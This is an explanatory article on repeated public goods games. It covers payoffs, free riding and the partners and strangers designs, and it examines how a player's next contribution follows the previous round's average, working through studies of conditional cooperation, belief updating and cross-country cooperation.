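# How the average of past contributions shapes conditional cooperation in repeated public goods games

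## What is a repeated public goods game, and who is a conditional cooperator?

A public goods game is an experiment in which each member of a small group receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the money in the pool and shares it equally among all the members, including those who put in nothing. In the repeated version, the players make this decision over several rounds, usually ten, and learn after each round how much the group contributed. Economists and psychologists use the game to study cooperation when a group does best if everybody gives, but each member does better by keeping the money.

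A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who don't pay for it. CORE Econ's *Repeated interaction*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, gives the example of four farmers who share an irrigation project. Any farmer can spend $10 on its upkeep, and each payment raises each farmer's income by $8. If all four pay, each ends up $22 ahead. If only three pay, they each end up $14 ahead, while the fourth ends up $24 ahead.

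The laboratory game has the same structure. Many players give more when the others gave more in the previous round. Researchers call these players conditional cooperators but disagree about why they behave this way.

### The rules and the payoffs

*Public Goods*, Ledyard's (1993) survey of the early experiments, describes a version of the game played with envelopes. Four students get $5 each, and each puts anything from nothing to $5 into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. Every dollar contributed therefore returns 50 cents to each student, including the one who contributed it. Those 50 cents are the marginal per capita return, the amount each player gets back from one unit contributed by anyone.

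In the standard design the marginal per capita return is 0.4. The economists Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave each of four players 20 tokens per round, which the players could keep or invest in a "project". They worded the instructions neutrally. If g stands for a player's contribution and π for what the player earns in the round, then player i earns

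π_i = 20 − g_i + 0.4 × (g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4)

The term 20 − g_i is the money the player keeps, and the rest of the formula is the player's share of the pool. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, explained the same formula to their subjects and had them answer ten control questions about it before anyone made a decision. Every subject answered all ten correctly, so it is hard to attribute contributions in that experiment to misunderstanding the rules.

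When a player contributes a token, each of the four players gets 0.4, or 1.6 in total, so the group gains 0.6. The contributor gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, losing 0.6. The table shows the payoffs for groups in which every player gives either all 20 tokens or none.

| Players who give 20 | Tokens in the pool | Earnings of a player who gives 20 | Earnings of a player who gives 0 | Earnings of the whole group |
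|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 60 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 40 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

If everyone contributes all 20 of their tokens, each player earns 32. If no one contributes, each earns 20. If three players contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. A lone contributor does worst, earning 8.

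### Why a selfish player gives nothing

Suppose that a player in the table switches from giving 20 to giving 0 while the others stay as they are. The player's earnings go from 32 to 44, or from 24 to 36, or from 16 to 28, or from 8 to 20. The gain is 12 tokens every time. The formula makes the reason plain once the others' contributions stand apart from the player's own. If m is the average contribution of the other three, the player earns

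π_i = 20 − 0.6 × g_i + 1.2 × m

In a single round the player controls only g_i, and each token contributed costs the player 0.6, however much the others give. The others' contributions still raise the player's earnings. In CORE Econ's example, the other three give 10 each, and a player earns 26 by also giving 10 or 32 by giving nothing. Each player would also earn 32 if all four gave everything. Game theorists call giving nothing a dominant strategy because it is the best reply to anything the others might do, so the player doesn't need to guess what they will give.

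Repeating the game does not change this for players who care only about their own money, as long as everybody knows which round is the last. In a game of ten rounds, such a player gives nothing in round ten, whatever happened before, because no round follows it. The only selfish reason to give in round nine would be to encourage the others to give in round ten, and nobody will give then, so nobody gives in round nine either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round back to the first. Andreoni (1988) points out in *Why Free Ride?* that the game has a unique equilibrium, with zero contributions in every round. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

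For giving nothing to be dominant in one round, a player only has to want money and understand the payoffs. Backward induction from the last round also requires that the players know this about one another, and know that the others know it. Andreoni describes what can happen otherwise, drawing on work by the economist David Kreps and colleagues on a related game, the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player suspects that some of the others have not yet seen the advantage of free riding, or will respond to a contribution by contributing. Free riding in round one would teach them to do the same. With the standard payoffs, giving all 20 tokens costs 12, and if that moves the other three from giving nothing to giving everything in the next round, it brings in 24. A selfish player who thinks the chance of this is above one half gains on average by contributing early and stopping near the end. So early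 contributions alone do not prove kindness.

The argument that selfish players will contribute nothing starts from the last round, so it doesn't apply when no round is known to be the last. The farmers in CORE Econ's example face the same decision every year, and they may all pay for upkeep out of self-interest, because a farmer who stops paying risks the collapse of the arrangement. Most laboratory experiments on conditional cooperation avoid this complication by announcing the number of rounds.

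### Partners, strangers and the previous average

A player's chance of influencing others depends on who will be in the group next round. Andreoni designed an experiment around this, in which people played ten rounds in groups of five. He randomly reassigned 20 people to new groups after every round and kept another 15 in the same groups throughout. He called the first set Strangers and the second Partners, and researchers still use these names for the two designs. Partners can contribute now to encourage each other to contribute later. For Strangers, every round is close to a one-round game, so a selfish Stranger has no reason to contribute in any round.

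Players in a "strangers" design can still meet again, though. In Fehr and Gächter's version, with 24 people in a session and groups of four, the chance of meeting the same three people in the next round is 1 in 1,771, but the chance of meeting at least one of them is roughly one in three. The design still works because players are anonymous and cannot tell when they meet again.

In the plain version of the game, Fehr and Gächter told players only their group's total contribution after each round. From this a player can work out the previous average, which is the mean contribution of the other group members in the round just played. If a player gave 10 and the total was 46, the other three gave 36 between them and the previous average is 12. The player can't tell whether all three gave 12 or, for example, two gave 18 and the third gave nothing. Among strangers, most of the other members will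 be in a different group in the next round, so a player who follows the previous average is mostly not repaying the people who produced it.

Players typically start by contributing more than the selfish prediction. Fehr and Gächter report a survey of 12 experiments in which average contributions in the early rounds were between 40 and 60 percent of the endowment, the money each player starts with. In the last round, 73 percent of the 1,042 players gave nothing, and many of the rest gave close to nothing. CORE Econ plots results from 16 cities, among them Copenhagen, Chengdu, Riyadh and Melbourne. The average contribution fell in every city, from between about 8 and 14 out of 20 in round one to between about 1 and 9 in round ten. Ledyard gives a reason to expect such variation. He counts at least twelve choices that went into even the envelope experiment, including the number of players and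 whether they may talk, and for each of them at least one experimenter had found a significant effect on contributions. Contributions therefore tend to start near half the endowment and decline, but the starting level varies. Researchers still disagree about why the decline happens.

### Free riders and conditional cooperators

A free rider contributes nothing, whatever the others do. A conditional cooperator is a player who contributes more when others contribute more, or when the player expects them to. A single contribution of zero doesn't show which type a player is, because a conditional cooperator who expects nothing from the others also gives nothing. By round ten of a typical game, a free rider and a disappointed conditional cooperator may be making the same choices.

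To separate them, an experimenter needs to know what the same person would do in other circumstances. Fischbacher and colleagues asked each subject to fill in a table with 21 entries, one for every average (0 to 20, in whole tokens) that the other three might contribute. This is a form of the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in each possible situation. A free rider's table contains 21 zeros. A conditional cooperator's entries rise with the others' average, and someone who matches the others exactly writes 0 next to 0, 1 next to 1, and so on to 20.

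So that the answers affected earnings, the experimenters used a die to pick one member of each group, whose contribution then came from the table. The other three contributed amounts they had chosen separately. In the paper's example, these three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth player's table listed a contribution of 5 for that average. The pool then held 23 tokens and the fourth player earned 24.2, but she would have earned 27.2 if her table had been all zeros. Going along with the others cost her 3 tokens, and since the subjects played only once, she could not hope to win them back by encouraging others to contribute more.

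Definitions of a conditional cooperator differ in whether they depend on beliefs, which matters in repeated play. *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* (Chaudhuri, 2010), a survey of later work, defines conditional cooperators as people whose contributions rise with what they believe the group's average contribution to be. In the table, the others' average is given, so players don't need to form a belief about it. In a repeated game, players choose at the same moment, without knowing what the others will give. Their evidence is the previous average, and they may expect the same again or expect less because they think others will cut back.

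The term "conditional cooperator" describes how a person's contribution relates to the others' contributions, whatever the motive. Fischbacher and colleagues allow that conditional cooperation may be a motive in its own right or a by-product of another, such as a dislike of unequal earnings or a wish to return kindness.

### Norms and aspirations

A social norm is one possible explanation for the relation. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes two kinds. A descriptive norm is what people in a group do, or what others see or believe them to do. An injunctive norm is what people in the group approve of, or what others believe they approve of. The two can conflict, as when a visitor to a parking garage sees handbills and paper cups all over the floor and infers that people there litter, but knows that most of them think littering is wrong. According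 to the paper, people follow descriptive norms because common behavior is probably sensible, and injunctive norms because they expect approval or disapproval.

The previous average is descriptive. An average of 12 is a fact about what three people did, not about what they think anyone ought to do. Players may well bring injunctive norms into the laboratory, such as the norm that one should return a favor or that everybody should do a fair share. The average then matters to them because it determines how much the norm requires them to contribute in this round.

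Players might also use the average as a standard of success. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, doubted that people search out the best option available. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) proposed that they sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, divided by what psychologists call the aspiration level. In Simon's example, a person selling a house has settled on $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, the seller has to accept or refuse each before the next comes in, and the seller takes the first that reaches $15,000. Simon called this satisficing. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) stressed that the aspiration level changes with experience, rising where good options are plentiful and falling where they are scarce. A player in a public goods game could satisfice too, by repeating a contribution after a satisfactory round and changing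 it after a disappointing one. The player's behavior would then depend heavily on the source of the aspiration level, which could plausibly be the player's own past earnings or the group's past conduct.

These readings are hard to tell apart from behavior alone, partly because of the payoff formula. With a player's own contribution held fixed, each extra token in the others' average adds 1.2 tokens to the player's earnings. When the others are generous, giving is therefore common and the player earns well. Someone who wants to repay generosity, someone who wants to do what is usual and someone who looks only at the money could all give more after such a round. When contributions follow the previous average, what are players responding to, and can that response keep cooperation going?

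## Do people move toward the average of the previous round?

In *Conditional Cooperation and Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, Keser and van Winden (2000) tested whether players follow the previous average, using 160 students in Amsterdam. They looked at whether each student gave more or less than the others in one round, then at which way that student's contribution moved in the next. About four out of five changes went toward the others' average. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a player who ignores everybody else can produce nearly the same figure.

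### Partners and strangers over 25 rounds

The students played 25 rounds in groups of four, with 10 tokens each per round. Each token a player kept earned 10 Dutch cents, and each token in the pool earned 5 cents for each of the four members, so the marginal per capita return was 0.5. Forty students played as partners, in ten groups, and the other 120 as strangers, in six sessions of 20 people. After each round, players learned only their group's total contribution.

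In a session of strangers, people keep influencing each other through the players they meet, so a whole session counts as one independent observation. Keser and van Winden therefore ran six such sessions. Earlier comparisons had few sessions and contradicted each other. Andreoni found that strangers gave more than partners, but the economist Rachel Croson repeated the design and found the reverse.

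In Amsterdam, partners gave 4.53 tokens on average and strangers gave 1.90. Partners already gave more in round one. Strangers' contributions then fell steadily, while partners' contributions held up until a sharp drop near the end. Average contributions over the whole game also varied more across groups of partners, from 1.00 to 9.45 tokens, than across sessions of strangers, from 0.98 to 2.61.

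Groups that contributed more in the first round also tended to contribute more in the rest of the game. Keser and van Winden ranked groups by their average contribution in the first round and again by their average over the other 24 rounds. The rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.91 for the partners' groups and 0.94 for the strangers' sessions. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) describes a similar persistence in 134 Honduran villages. We would expect this correlation if players responded to each other's opening contributions, but also if they ignored each other, since four generous people would start high and stay high anyway. Distinguishing the two explanations requires looking at how individual players change their contributions.

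### Which way contributions move

Keser and van Winden tested whether players who change their contribution move it toward the others' previous average, lowering it if they gave more than that average and raising it if they gave less. The table gives their counts for all 24 steps from one round to the next.

| Own contribution compared with the others' average | Cases | Raised | Lowered | Unchanged |
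|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners, above | 387 | 42 | 188 | 157 |
| Partners, below | 379 | 161 | 32 | 186 |
| Partners, equal | 194 | 30 | 10 | 154 |
| Strangers, above | 926 | 111 | 508 | 307 |
| Strangers, below | 1,491 | 320 | 58 | 1,113 |
| Strangers, equal | 463 | 69 | 15 | 379 |

Players usually left their contribution unchanged, partners in 52 percent of cases and strangers in 62 percent. Some of this is free riding, as 24 strangers gave nothing in any round and account for 576 of the strangers' 2,880 cases. When players who were above or below the others' average did change their contribution, they usually moved toward it. This was true of 349 of 423 changes among partners (82.5 percent) and 828 of 997 among strangers (83.0 percent).

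Keser and van Winden treat movement toward the previous round's average as one part of conditional cooperation, which they call reactive behavior, in which players respond to what the others have just done. The other part is future-oriented behavior, which depends on expecting to meet the same people again. Their evidence for future-oriented behavior comes from the start and end of the game. In the first round, when players had nothing to react to, partners gave more than strangers. Near the end, many players stopped giving. Excluding those who always gave nothing or always gave everything, 63 percent of partners and 64 percent of strangers contributed in at least half of the earlier rounds and then gave nothing in the last one or more rounds. The strangers' figure fits this explanation less well, since strangers had little shared future to begin with.

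People might reciprocate as a tactic, to encourage others to keep giving, or because they think one ought to return what one gets. Tactical reciprocity should be stronger among partners, since strangers gain little from it. But the shares for the two groups were nearly identical, at 82.5 and 83.0 percent, and Keser and van Winden conclude that the tactical motive was not the main one.

Strangers do sometimes meet again, but it would be odd if that produced as much tactical giving as a fixed group does.

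### What people plan when they have time to think

Keser and van Winden based their idea of a signal followed by matching partly on an earlier tournament. In *Strategically Planned Behavior in Public Good Experiments*, Keser (2000) invited economists, psychologists and mathematicians to write complete strategies for a 25-round game. A computer then played the strategies against each other in every possible group of four. Fifty-nine people sent in strategies for the first run, in June 1994. They saw the results and could revise their strategies twice, and 50 strategies took part in the last run.

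Each player in this game had 20 tokens per round. The first token a player kept earned 40 points and the twentieth only 2, while each contributed token earned 15 points for every group member. A selfish player therefore kept 13 tokens and gave 7, whatever the others did. Keser chose this design because every mistake looks like generosity when the selfish choice is zero, whereas here a confused player could give too much or too little. Each player earned 1,200 points a round if all four gave everything, and 784 if all four gave 7.

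The typical strategy in the last run was to start by contributing all 20 tokens, as a signal of willingness to cooperate. After that, it matched the others' average contribution from the previous round but never went below 7. In the last round or two, it dropped to 7 regardless of what had happened. Not every strategy had all these features, but 62 percent opened with 20 tokens, 30 of the 50 used the previous average (of the others or of the whole group), and 39 finished with 7. Average contributions rose from 10.36 tokens in the first run to 14.67 in the third as participants gained experience.

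In Keser's simulations, small departures from exact matching made a large difference. Each group starts at 20 tokens, and each player then always gives the previous round's average, one token more, or one token less. With two exact matchers and two players who give one less, contributions fall to 7. If players who give one more replace the two exact matchers, contributions stay at about 19.5.

In the tournament, matching was clearly a tactic. Groups stayed together for 25 rounds, and Keser describes reciprocity as a means of achieving cooperation. That explanation fits the strangers in Amsterdam less well, because they moved toward the average when doing so could hardly help them. Some people may follow the rule as a strategy and others out of habit.

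The participants were also academics with time to think, and only one of them per run received money. Keser compared their strategies with the behavior of 48 subjects who had played the same game live. The submitted rules set the contribution between 1 token below the previous average and 3 above it. When Keser fitted the same kind of rule to the live players, the estimates ranged from 8 tokens below to 9 above. Live players respond to the average, but much less exactly than the submitted rules do.

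### A player who ignores everyone

Suppose a player ignores the others and picks a whole number from 0 to 10 at random each round, while the others give 5 on average. If the player has just given 8, eight of the ten other possible contributions are lower, so 80 percent of the possible changes go in the direction of the others' average. That share is 100 percent after a 10 and 60 percent after a 6. Across starting contributions from 6 to 10 it averages 80 percent, and the same is true from 0 to 4, even though the player isn't responding to the others.

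This player therefore scores 80 percent on Keser and van Winden's test without reacting to anyone. If all four players choose this way, so the others' average also varies, the score is 75 percent. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. After an unusually high or low value, the next one tends to be closer to the middle.

Real players change their contributions less often than this. If the player instead repeats the last contribution half of the time and draws a new number otherwise, the contribution stays the same in about 55 percent of rounds, between the Amsterdam figures of 52 and 62 percent. Of the changes, 80 percent still go toward the average.

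This doesn't mean the Amsterdam result is all noise. How much noise contributes depends on how widely each player's contributions vary. A player who moves at random among 7, 8 and 9 while the others average 5 is always above the average, but only half of this player's changes are down toward it. We can't tell from the counts in the table whether the students' contributions varied this narrowly or more widely. Keser and van Winden's significance test doesn't help either, because it compares 83 percent with 50, and 50 is the wrong benchmark if noise alone can give 75 or 80.

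Noise also weakens the argument about tactics. If it produced much of the 83 percent in both conditions, the shares could be equal even if partners reacted to each other more than strangers did. This objection doesn't apply to the tournament, because a written instruction to match the previous average is not a product of chance, but the tournament is better evidence of how people plan than of how they play live.

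Some players do contribute erratically. In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) pooled 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants and sorted the players by the shape of their contributions over time. They classed 21.4 percent as Switchers, whose contributions in one round barely predict those in the next. The correlation between Switchers' contributions and those of their peers was 0.14, compared with 0.41 for everyone else. Hausladen and colleagues think that Switchers are trying out strategies rather than choosing at random, but this makes little difference for the test in Amsterdam. The length of the game may matter more. Switchers made up 41 percent of players in 7-round games, 10 percent in 20-round games and none in 30-round games, so a 25-round experiment probably had few of them.

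### Holding the player's own contribution fixed

Separating following from noise requires comparing rounds in which a player gave the same amount but the others gave different amounts. Suppose a player gave 8 in two rounds, and the others averaged 3 in one and 7 in the other. Keser and van Winden's count classes the player as above the average in both. A player who ignores the others will, on average, give the same amount after either round, while one who follows them will give less after the round in which they averaged 3.

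A regression makes this comparison over many rounds at once. Write c for the player's contribution, m for the others' average and t for the round:

c_t = a + b × c_(t−1) + d × m_(t−1)

The coefficient b measures habit, and d measures how the player responds to the others, holding the player's own previous contribution fixed. Someone who matches the previous average has b = 0 and d = 1. The random player has b = 0 and d = 0, and the version who repeats their own last contribution half the time has b = 0.5 and d = 0.

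Even this can mislead in a fixed group, because the others' average partly reflects what the player did earlier, and because everybody may be cutting back at the same time for reasons of their own. An experimenter can remove both problems by setting the others' contributions in advance and varying them at random between players. (Fischbacher and colleagues' table goes further and varies the average for each person.)

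To learn how people respond to others' past contributions, an experiment has to vary those contributions as well as fix them, so that some participants face generous players and others stingy ones. Zinchenko, Timokhov and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits explain levels of norm compliance during the COVID-19 pandemic*, ran an experiment in Russia and Switzerland that gave each participant three fellow players whose contributions came from recordings of an older study. They measured conformity as the gap between a participant's contribution and the others' previous median. This gap had a correlation of 0.999 with the participant's total contributions, as one would expect if everyone faced much the same recordings. In that case, the measure only shows how much the person gave.

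Several recent studies relate contributions to the previous average without holding the player's own last contribution fixed. In *Cooperation in the face of disaster*, Luistro Jonsson, Jonsson and Han (2025) fitted a line for each participant in a 20-round game, relating the participant's contribution to the others' average in the previous round. They classified people as conditional cooperators if the line rose and crossed half the endowment, as it did for 60 percent of players in the standard game. Such a line can rise by chance, though not through regression to the mean. A player whose random contributions center on half the endowment will get a rising line about half the time and then count as a conditional cooperator.

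Luistro Jonsson and colleagues also repeated the test of direction. In some versions of their game, a group that gave too little risked losing its earnings. Players in those versions moved toward the group less than players in the standard game did. Noise is present in every version, so the difference suggests that some of the movement in the standard game is a real response, unless the threat of losses also made players' contributions less noisy.

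*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) attributes contributions in games with the usual linear payoffs mostly to reciprocity. Many of its games had only two players, so the previous average was what the other person gave. Pairs with equal resources contributed about 70 percent of their endowments, with little change over 20 rounds. This is good evidence that cooperation can last between two people who stay together, but weaker evidence about strangers in groups of four.

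An older paper, *Motives for Giving* (Ashley, Ball and Eckel, 2010), has the regression closest to the test described above. It reanalyzed two classic experiments, one with fixed groups and one, by Andreoni, in which groups changed every round. The regression controlled for each player's own last two contributions and estimated separate responses for players above and below the others' average. Players who had given more than the others cut back by about 60 percent of the excess, so someone who had given 5 tokens more would give about 3 fewer than if the others had matched them. Players who had given less showed no detectable response.

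In the Amsterdam table, partners below the average raised their contributions in 161 of 193 changes, but this may owe a good deal to players recovering from their own low contributions rather than matching others. The upward half of the pattern disappears in these two data sets after controlling for the player's own past. Ashley and colleagues point out that Keser and van Winden counted the directions of changes and not their sizes.

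The downward response was about the same size in the fixed and changing groups (0.65 and 0.61 of the excess). This supports, with a better measure, Keser and van Winden's claim that strangers react as strongly as partners, though the two experiments also differed in group size, returns and wording.

The estimate for players above the average has its own weakness. The excess is the player's contribution minus the others' average, so it depends partly on the player's own contribution. If high contributions are less stable than zeros, as they would be in a group with a few committed free riders, the regression could wrongly attribute some of the fall in contributions to the others' average. Including that average as a separate term would reduce this problem, and varying it randomly would be better still.

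## How does the last average become the next contribution?

The previous average can influence a player's next contribution in two steps. It changes what the player expects the others to give, and that expectation changes what the player gives. A regression of contributions on the previous average, like the one by Ashley and colleagues, combines the two steps. If players respond weakly, they may doubt that the others will repeat their contributions, or they may fully expect it but adjust their own contributions little in response. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to measure both what players expect and how much they would give at each level of expected contributions.

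### What players would give for each average

Fischbacher and colleagues' contribution table measures what players would give. People can write anything in a table if it costs them nothing, so the experimenters used a die to decide whose table would count.

Each student had a one in four chance that their contribution would come from the table. If it did, the choices of three other people determined which single row counted. A student who carelessly wrote 15 next to an average of 3 might have had to contribute 15, so it made sense to fill in each row as if it would count.

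Here are six of the 21 rows for four invented players:

| Others' average | Free rider | Perfect matcher | Imperfect matcher | Triangle contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| 16 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The imperfect matcher gives more when the others give more, but still less than they do, which economists call imperfect conditional cooperation. The triangle contributor also gives more as the others' contributions rise to about the middle of the possible range, then gives less as they rise further.

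In the 2001 experiment, half of the 44 students filled in tables that rose with the others' average, but only four students matched it exactly. When conditional cooperators didn't match the average, they mostly gave less, and only 11.9 percent of their entries were above it. Thirteen students wrote only zeros, and six filled in tables that rose and then fell as the others' average increased. The students later filled in the table again with no money at stake and gave nearly the same answers. Some critics still suspect that part of the pattern comes from confusion about the payoffs.

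### Ten rounds with stated beliefs

A single table can't show how expectations change from round to round, or whether people act on what they wrote. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) therefore had 140 students in Zurich fill in the table and also play ten ordinary rounds. The payoffs were standard, and the groups of four changed at random after every round. Three of the six sessions began with the table, and the other three began with the ten rounds. Students learned about the second part only after finishing the first.

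In each round, the students also guessed how much the other three would give on average. An exact guess earned 3 points, a guess one token off earned 2, and a guess two tokens off earned 1. Fischbacher and Gächter kept this reward small so that students would state what they actually expected. With a large reward, a student who gave a lot could have guessed low as insurance against the others giving little.

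Based on their tables, 55 percent of the students were conditional cooperators, 23 percent were free riders, 12 percent were triangle contributors, and 10 percent fitted none of these types. Only 13 of the 140 matched the others exactly. In a straight line fitted to all the tables, the average student gives 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token of the others' average, or a little over 5 when the others average 10.

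The order of the two parts made no detectable difference. Students who had just watched contributions fall for ten rounds filled in their tables no less generously than students who had not yet played. This is good evidence that the tables measure something fairly stable about people, at least over a 90-minute session.

The tables agreed only loosely with live play, however. Students with steeper tables tended to respond more strongly to their own beliefs during the ten rounds, but the rank correlation was only 0.39. Although 23 percent wrote only zeros, as a free rider would, only 14 percent contributed nothing in all ten rounds, so at least 9 percent of the students contributed something in play despite their tables.

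### How expectations follow the average

Contributions and beliefs fell in all six sessions. Beliefs fell by about three quarters of a token per round, and the students' average contribution was almost always lower than what they expected of one another. Fischbacher and Gächter looked for a rule that would produce each round's belief from what a student already thought and had just seen. Writing m for the others' average, they estimated

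belief_t = 0.118 + 0.415 × m_(t−1) + 0.569 × belief_(t−1)

If a student expects the others to give 10 tokens and then learns that they gave 6, the new belief is 0.118 + 0.415 × 6 + 0.569 × 10, or about 8.3. The student overestimated by 4 tokens and lowers the belief by 1.7. If the others keep giving 6, the belief falls to 7.3, then to 6.8, and levels off near 6. The two weights add up to 0.984, close to 1, so the new belief is practically a weighted average of the old belief and the latest observation.

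Fischbacher and Gächter also tried adding the others' contributions from earlier rounds to the rule, but only those from the last round had a detectable effect. Earlier rounds still influence the current belief through the previous belief, which already reflects them. Repeatedly replacing the previous belief with its own formula gives the last round's average a weight of 0.415, the one before it 0.569 × 0.415 = 0.236, and the one before that 0.134. After many rounds, the last three averages carry about four fifths of the weight on past averages.

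Players' expectations are therefore close to an average of everything they have seen, with recent rounds counting more. Someone who saw generous early rounds may still expect high contributions after one low round, and may keep giving accordingly. In a regression that holds a player's own last contribution fixed but leaves out beliefs, this slow adjustment can look like habit.

The rule was much the same in rounds two to five as in the later rounds, and including the round number did not improve it. It accounts for 64 percent of the variation in beliefs, a lot for a rule with two inputs. But it describes the 140 people as a group, and individuals may have adjusted faster or more slowly.

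### From expectation to contribution

Once a player's belief is known, the table yields a prediction. If a student expects the others to give 8 and wrote 4 next to 8, the predicted contribution is 4. If students acted exactly on their tables, this prediction would be all that mattered, and the belief would have no further effect. Fischbacher and Gächter instead estimated

contribution = −0.473 + 0.242 × predicted contribution + 0.666 × belief

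The student in the example would give about 5.8 tokens, not 4. The same equation predicts that a free rider who expects others to give 8 would give almost 5, although 14 percent of the students gave nothing in any round. The weights describe the students as a group and can't be right for every student.

The equation is easier to interpret without the 10 percent of students whose tables fitted no type. Excluding them raises the weight on the predicted contribution to 0.443 and lowers the weight on the belief to 0.545. The weights add up to almost 1, so a student's contribution is roughly a weighted average of what their table predicts and what they believe the others will give. A perfect matcher gives exactly what they believe the others will give. Students therefore behaved like a mixture of their own table and a perfect matcher. Because most tables were below perfect matching, this mixture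 meant that students generally contributed more in play than their tables predicted.

Students' contributions started out closer to matching their beliefs and ended up closer to the tables they had written. In the first five rounds, the weights were 0.385 on the table and 0.582 on the belief. In the last five, they were 0.614 and 0.376.

Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that players gave more than their tables called for as an investment, to keep the others' expectations and contributions up even though the groups kept changing. This fits the shift over time, since such an investment returns less when few rounds remain.

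The estimates imply, though, that a selfish player would lose by giving more early on to raise others' later contributions. Suppose one person in a session of 24 gives an extra token in round one. If everybody follows the estimated rules, the others together give a little under 2 more tokens over the remaining nine rounds. But each of them has only a 3 in 23 chance of being in the giver's group in a given round, so the giver gets back about 0.1 of a token after paying 0.6. Players would have had a reason to do this only if they also valued the others' gains or overestimated their own influence.

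Measurement error probably explains some of the gap between tables and play. If a student's table records the student's preferences with errors, the regression gives the table too little weight and shifts part of the missing weight to beliefs, which are correlated with the table. The table's weight rose from 0.242 to 0.443 when Fischbacher and Gächter dropped the least consistent tables, which is consistent with this explanation. Measurement error doesn't obviously explain why the tables predicted better in later rounds.

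Causation could also run from the contribution to the belief. Students stated their beliefs in the same round they chose what to give, and someone who has decided to give a lot may assume that others will too. That would make the estimated weight on beliefs too large. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to change people's expectations and see whether their contributions follow.

### Conditional cooperation in larger and more varied samples

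Students in Zurich are a narrow sample. Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies*, note that 16 of the 18 studies in an earlier review of such experiments took place in six rich Western countries. The few studies elsewhere, in Russia, Vietnam and Colombia and among forest user groups in Ethiopia, found similar rates of conditional cooperation.

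Weber and colleagues ran the same one-round experiment with students in the United States, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Turkey. They chose Morocco and Turkey because these are among the countries culturally most distant from the other two, as measured by survey answers about values. Every student filled in a contribution table, chose a single contribution and stated how much they expected the others to contribute. The tables differed little between the four countries. Moroccan and Turkish students contributed less, mostly because they expected less from the others.

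In a one-round game there is no previous average, so these expectations must come from life outside the laboratory. Weber and colleagues cite a survey in which 20 percent of people in Morocco and 14 percent in Turkey thought that most people were trying to take advantage of them, compared with 6 percent in the United States and 5 percent in the United Kingdom. The comparison is between students of similar age and education. The general populations of the four countries may differ more.

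In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) had 7,236 adults fill in a contribution table with 11 rows. The samples were representative of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States by age, gender and income. The line fitted to each person's answers rose for 82 percent of people, was flat for 15 percent and fell for 3 percent.

The 82 percent is not comparable with the 55 percent in Zurich, because it counts everyone whose line rises at all. That includes triangle contributors whose tables peak late and about half of the people who fill in the rows at random. The flat lines are more informative because a free rider's line is flat, so at most 15 percent of these adults were free riders, compared with 23 percent of the Zurich students. Low stakes may partly explain the difference, since participants did several tasks and were paid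 for only one.

The same people also played a trust game, in which one person sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Receivers with steeper lines in the public goods game returned more to senders who had sent most of their money, and less to senders who had sent little or nothing. We would expect this if a steep line reflects a habit of treating people as they treat others. General generosity does not easily explain it, because it would raise returns to everybody.

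Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, covered far more countries with a much simpler game. They had considered a game with a full range of contributions, but some participants in trials in six countries had trouble understanding it. In the final version, 50,339 people in 125 countries chose between receiving $100 and receiving $70. If a person and an anonymous partner from the same country both took the $70, the experimenters would donate $400 to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69 percent took the smaller amount, ranging from 28 percent in Egypt to over 90 percent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan.

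This gives the level of cooperation in each country but not the share of conditional cooperators, since each person made only one choice. The researchers also asked people how many others they expected to cooperate. According to the University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate* (2026), an account of the team's later paper in *Science*, people who expected more cooperation were much more likely to cooperate themselves. The link was very strong in Finland and much weaker in Egypt. On average people expected only 47 percent of others to cooperate, and they were too pessimistic in 124 of the 125 countries. By contrast, the Zurich students usually expected more than their groups gave.

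The donation in this game requires both partners to cooperate, so even someone who cares only about the climate, and has no wish to return a kindness, should cooperate more readily when expecting the partner to. For a person who thinks the partner has a 47 percent chance of cooperating, giving up $30 produces an expected donation of $188. At 69 percent, it would be $276. The standard public goods game lacks this reason to match others' cooperation, because a contributed token adds 1.6 tokens to the group's earnings whatever the others do. The contrast between Finland and Egypt could reflect how much people care about the donation as well as how much they reciprocate.

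The team also changed people's expectations directly by telling a randomly chosen group that most of the world's population regards climate change as a serious problem. This group then expected more cooperation and cooperated more. Because the group was chosen at random, cooperators merely assuming that others are like them can't explain the result. But the information may also have persuaded people that the cause was worth more, so the experiment doesn't show that higher expectations alone raised cooperation.

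In *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, Malthouse and colleagues (2026) studied groups that could solve a shared problem together or buy private solutions. They found that conditional cooperation and early contributions helped groups reach a public solution in every country.

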